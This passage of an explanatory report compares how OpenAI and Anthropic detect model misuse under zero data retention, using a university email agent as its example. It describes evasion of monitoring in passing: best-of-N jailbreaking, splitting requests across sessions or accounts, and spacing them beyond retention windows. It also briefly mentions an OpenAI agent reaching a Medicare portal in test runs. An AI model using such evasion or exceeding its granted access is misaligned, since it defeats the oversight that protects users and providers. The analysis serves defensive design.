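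OpenAI now wants to use that sample in its own defence. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI claimed in a brief filed on 23 October that its expert had found only 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that, as of 2 November, the court was still considering whether to decide the main claims without a trial. The request for sanctions also appears undecided.

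The student-services office is a much smaller target, but it could face similar demands. At about 42 emails per working day, it would hold roughly 1,800 messages at a time if it kept the text for two months, and 7,500 if it kept everything for a year of three terms. A court could order it to produce any that were relevant to a case. Under FERPA, an American university must usually try to warn students before it obeys a subpoena for their records, so that they can object.

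European courts can order disclosure too. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), one company in a building dispute wanted the other's staff attendance register as evidence. The Court of Justice held that a judge must weigh the interests of the people listed in such a register and consider whether a version without names would be enough. A court that wanted the agent's log would have to do the same for Maya and Jo.

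Routine deletion has to begin before a dispute arises. If a student's lawyer threatens to sue an American university, the university must keep whatever may be relevant, even text due for deletion the next day. It can still delete other students' messages on schedule, but only if its system can preserve one session without preserving the whole log.

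## Can a model provider detect misuse without reading or keeping the data?

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual setting under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after processing them, so a court can't demand them from the provider later and a thief can't steal them there. For the student-services office, the company that runs the model would keep no lasting copy of the news about Maya's father. However, the provider also can't compare today's requests with last week's. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took different positions on whether to offer their strongest models with ZDR. Both now have designs in which software checks for misuse over time and the provider's staff normally don't read the text, though somebody still has to store it.

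### Misuse that shows only across requests

Suppose a provider lets its model explain any question from an online quiz but forbids it to produce the whole answer key. Someone could still get the key by asking about each question in a separate session, and each request would look like homework. A classifier that checks each request alone has no basis for flagging the twentieth, because it has no record of the earlier ones.

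Each question is weak evidence, but the evidence adds up. Suppose one account in 10,000 is copying the quiz, and each question is twice as likely to come from a copier as from an ordinary pupil. After *n* questions, the odds that the account is copying are

(1 / 9,999) × 2ⁿ.

That is a probability of 0.02% after one question, 9% after ten and 77% after fifteen. The calculation overstates the evidence by treating every question as independent, since a diligent pupil might also work through the quiz in order. A high score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove copying. If the copier uses twenty accounts, the provider also has to work out that they belong together.

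Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a real example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Anyone who saw all 300 together would notice them immediately. Similarly, a thief with the university's access key can send requests that look ordinary individually but odd beside the office's usual traffic.

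A provider could delete the text and keep only a running score for each account, but that score would still be a kind of memory. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something over time. A score also records only what somebody decided to measure beforehand. If the provider learns about a second quiz next month, it will need the old text to find out who copied it, because the old scores won't show that.

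### What "zero" leaves out

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of the requests that customers' software sends to its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Customers need its approval for zero data retention (ZDR), and some features store data even then. The services for hosted agents and saved conversations aren't eligible for ZDR. A cache that speeds up repeated prompts may hold encrypted intermediate data for up to 24 hours. Outside tool servers have their own policies. A university with a ZDR agreement could therefore still leave copies of its students' emails with OpenAI if it built its agent on a feature that stores data.

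OpenAI also scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. If the scan flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review under every setting, including ZDR, because American law requires providers to report apparent abuse material. This exception is narrow and hard to object to, but if the scan wrongly flagged an innocent family photo, a reviewer would see it.

### How the dispute developed in 2026

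On 9 June Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs for its "covered models", the Mythos class. These included Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. The rule overrode existing ZDR arrangements for these models, including on other companies' clouds, but did not apply to less capable models. Anthropic said it needed the data because espionage and data-extortion campaigns can be detected only when software compares many requests.

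By default, Anthropic also prevented its employees from reading the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required longer storage.

In a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally accepted the case for monitoring but had difficulty with Anthropic keeping and reading the data. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers, change contracts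 and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal material or reports on drug safety, and these firms already had staff trained to handle it.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) adds that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period" without showing why that should be 30 days. An attacker can also get around any fixed period by spacing out requests, though the delay probably stops those unwilling to wait. The quiz copier could ask one question every five weeks and never have two in the same 30-day window, but twenty questions would then take nearly two years.

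OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that customers could keep ZDR while automated systems looked for patterns across related requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with the rule at Anthropic, which was competing with OpenAI for the same customers. But the two companies agreed about the underlying problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes OpenAI representative Houze on requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

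On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. It was therefore offering some customers its strongest public models without storing the data it had called necessary for detecting the worst misuse. It presumably thought the risk was acceptable for customers it had screened. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the arrangement later extended to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic designated a covered model on 9 November. The arrangement covers only customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it.

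Both products have since reached some customers. OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September. It had also promised a technical white paper that month. Its developer documentation now cites an appendix of one, but the citation doesn't show when OpenAI issued the paper or to whom. Anthropic started releasing an early version of EFS on 23 November. Two days later, OpenAI announced a small test of Private Inference, which is meant to hide customers' text from OpenAI even while the model is processing it. Private Inference is still in alpha and has no published price.

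### One email under each design

Suppose the university used a covered Claude model with the early version of EFS, and Maya's email arrived.

1. The agent sends the email to the model. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check it, as they do for every customer.
2. The university's own cloud account stores the prompt and the reply for 30 days, encrypted with keys that the university holds.
3. Anthropic's software, which the cloud company runs, scans the stored text for signs of sophisticated attacks. Jon Turow, who leads this work at Anthropic, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Metz, which could refer to how long each scan lasts or how much traffic it covers.
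4. If the software finds something, the university gets an alert with details of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic gets an alert too, but no access to the text.
5. The university's staff investigate and decide what to do.

PSP follows much the same path, with two options for storage. The table compares the designs as the companies describe them.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
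|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Storage the customer controls, or OpenAI's servers | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, according to the August preview | The customer |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's software, run by the cloud company |
| What the provider learns | The category and severity of the alert | That there is an alert; the details are unclear |
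| What the customer gets | The full alert | An alert with details of the transcripts |
| Who investigates | The customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |
| How to appeal | Share relevant text with OpenAI | The announcement describes no route |

OpenAI's documentation now requires customers who choose ZDR with PSP to set up their own storage. OpenAI's description of the version with storage on its own servers has changed since August. OpenAI calls this version "Private Retention", can impose it by making a model ineligible for ZDR, and excludes the text from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In August, OpenAI promised that customers would hold the keys to text on its servers. The documentation's passage on Private Retention says the logs are encrypted but doesn't say who holds the keys, so customers would need to ask OpenAI.

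Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options in EFS, so a university that wanted all three would have to turn on each one. The Stack reported in September that customers would store data under their own retention policies, but the early version still requires 30 days of retention. The text is then stored in the university's own account, and a court could order the university to hand it over.

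Neither announcement gives a false-alarm rate or reports an outside test, so readers can't tell from them how much more misuse either system catches than a check on single requests does.

The student-services office may not need either design. The retention rule applies only to Anthropic's strongest models, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that the company exempted its latest Opus model. The office doesn't need a model with advanced hacking skills to answer questions about deferrals, and an ordinary model under ZDR would leave fewer copies of students' emails. The office would have to weigh that against the risk that an ordinary model is more vulnerable to prompt injections, since OpenAI's newest model resisted them much better than its predecessor did.

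### Protecting text while software examines it

Redaction is the simplest technical protection. The office could remove names before storing or sending a prompt. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that detects and masks personal details. Its weights are public, so the office can run it on its own machines without sending the unredacted text to anyone. OpenAI calls its accuracy state of the art.

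Even without names, Maya's email would be recognisable. Removing more would protect her better but could remove the evidence of misuse. If an attacker sends a hundred students' files to one address, the repeated address reveals the attack. Replacing the address with the same code each time, as the office's log does with people, would hide it but keep the pattern.

Customer-held encryption keys protect stored text from anyone who copies the storage without the key. The customer can normally log each use of a key and withdraw access. But software has to decrypt ordinary encrypted text before searching it for an attack, and a language model needs the plain text of an email to answer it. The plain text is therefore in a computer's memory at some point, and the operator of that computer might copy it.

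Confidential computing addresses that moment. The processor sets aside an enclave, a sealed area whose contents the machine's operator can't read. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a protocol for sending private messages to a model in an enclave:

1. The user's device and the enclave exchange temporary keys and derive a secret that only they share.
2. The enclave proves that it is a genuine Nvidia H100 chip running in confidential mode. This step is called remote attestation.
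3. The device sends an encrypted and signed message with a number that is valid only once, so nobody can record the message and send it again.
4. The enclave decrypts the message and runs the model inside the sealed area.

Biderman and colleagues found that the delay was negligible with a model as large as Qwen-32B. Earlier methods either made answers worse or were several orders of magnitude slower.

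A provider could run its misuse detector in an enclave too and let only a short signal out. If the signal named one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity, it would have 32 possible values, enough to encode one letter of Maya's email. The provider would still learn which customer triggered the alert and when, and a run of alerts about biology from a small company may reveal something about its research.

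Attestation can establish which program is running, usually by having the chip sign a hash of it, but not whether that program is harmless. If the approved program copied every tenth email to the provider's staff, the attestation would still succeed. Someone the customer trusts therefore has to inspect the program, and again after each update. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's talk on OpenAI's work in this area, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges. Incidents are hard to investigate because engineers can't look at the text that made the system fail.

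*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists what else users still have to trust, including the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. It names Apple, Google and Meta among the companies that run such clouds in production. Anthropic has published an outline of its research on confidential inference but considers it too early to say what products might result.

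### Why aggregate statistics can't pick out one session

A provider can also let staff see only summaries of groups of conversations. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. A language model first summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, so analysts see broad topics instead of individual users.

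From the office's traffic, Clio might produce a group called "answer students' questions about postponing exams". The reply that disclosed what Jo had said in confidence would be in that group, among hundreds of harmless ones, and the group's title wouldn't show it. If that reply were unusual enough to form its own group, the minimum group size that protects Maya and Jo would remove the group and hide the mistake.

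Clio can reveal misuse spread across many conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. But a model still has to read every conversation to summarize it, so the system needs the text at least briefly. Investigators also need a way to trace a group of conversations back to the accounts before they can act.

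Differential privacy makes the limit exact. It is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would look nearly the same whether or not any one session was in the data. Let *A* and *B* be two sets of sessions that differ in a single session. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*A*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*B*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Now suppose an analyst looks at the result and tries to tell whether one particular harmful session is in the data. Let *S* be all the results that would make her answer yes, *f* the chance that she says yes when the session isn't there, and *d* the chance that she says yes when it is. The definition then gives

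*d* ≤ e^ε · *f*.

With ε = 1 and *f* = 1%, she detects the session at most 2.7% of the time. Better software can't raise this limit, because it applies to every way of reading the result.

Differential privacy can help a provider see whether a type of misuse is spreading, but it can't identify which session to stop. Suppose 40 sessions in a week opened a student's record and then wrote to an outside address. The system adds random noise to that count, typically about one session up or down when ε = 1, and publishes the total. Nobody can reliably tell from the total whether the true count was 40 or 41. A jump to 140 would be obvious, because the guarantee weakens as the difference between the counts grows. For a difference of *k* sessions, e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε).

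### When no provider employee can read a flagged case

Anthropic accepts that human review of flags helps to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. EFS gives that job to the customer, so a university that adopted it would need someone to answer the alerts. Gogia thinks ZDR moves the work of investigating without removing it. This may be an improvement for a large bank, whose own analysts know which strange requests are normal there, but a small university might have nobody who can judge whether a biologist's questions are dangerous.

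Under PSP, the provider would still have to decide whether to suspend an account, and it would base that decision on a category and a severity level. If most alerts were false, as in the example of the large organisation's agents, acting on every one would mainly punish innocent customers. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about false positives beyond the option to appeal. To prove in an appeal that the biologist's work was legitimate, the university might have to send OpenAI the conversations that ZDR was meant to keep from it. Customers can refuse to share their conversations, but they may not feel free to if their service depends on the appeal.

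New kinds of misuse also become harder to find. OpenAI discovered its agent's access to the Australian Medicare portal by reviewing its own stored test runs. Storing customer text would at least let a provider run an improved detector over the past 30 days, which plain ZDR rules out. But engineers improve a detector partly by reading the cases it nearly caught, and here they can't. They can learn from their own tests, from customers who volunteer examples and from consumer accounts, which ZDR never covered. They may learn little from those sources about, for example, fraud inside a company's automated payments.

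How well this works depends on who the abuser is. If a thief has stolen the university's key, alerting the university works well because it is a victim and has every reason to investigate. Alerts are less effective if the abuser is an employee, especially one who reads the alerts. If the customer itself is running the attack, it learns from the alert that it has been detected, and it also controls the stored evidence.

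Two features reduce this last problem. Customers need approval for ZDR, so a criminal can't simply sign up and switch it on. Both providers also receive their own alert, which lets them suspend an account without reading its text. Providers could keep a hash of each exchange, as the office does for its log, to tell whether the customer had removed or changed any text before a scan. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

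Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can also end ZDR for a particular customer and model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read any text the classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. This is fair to honest businesses that need to move their confidential work elsewhere, but it also gives dishonest customers time to stop before anyone starts reading.
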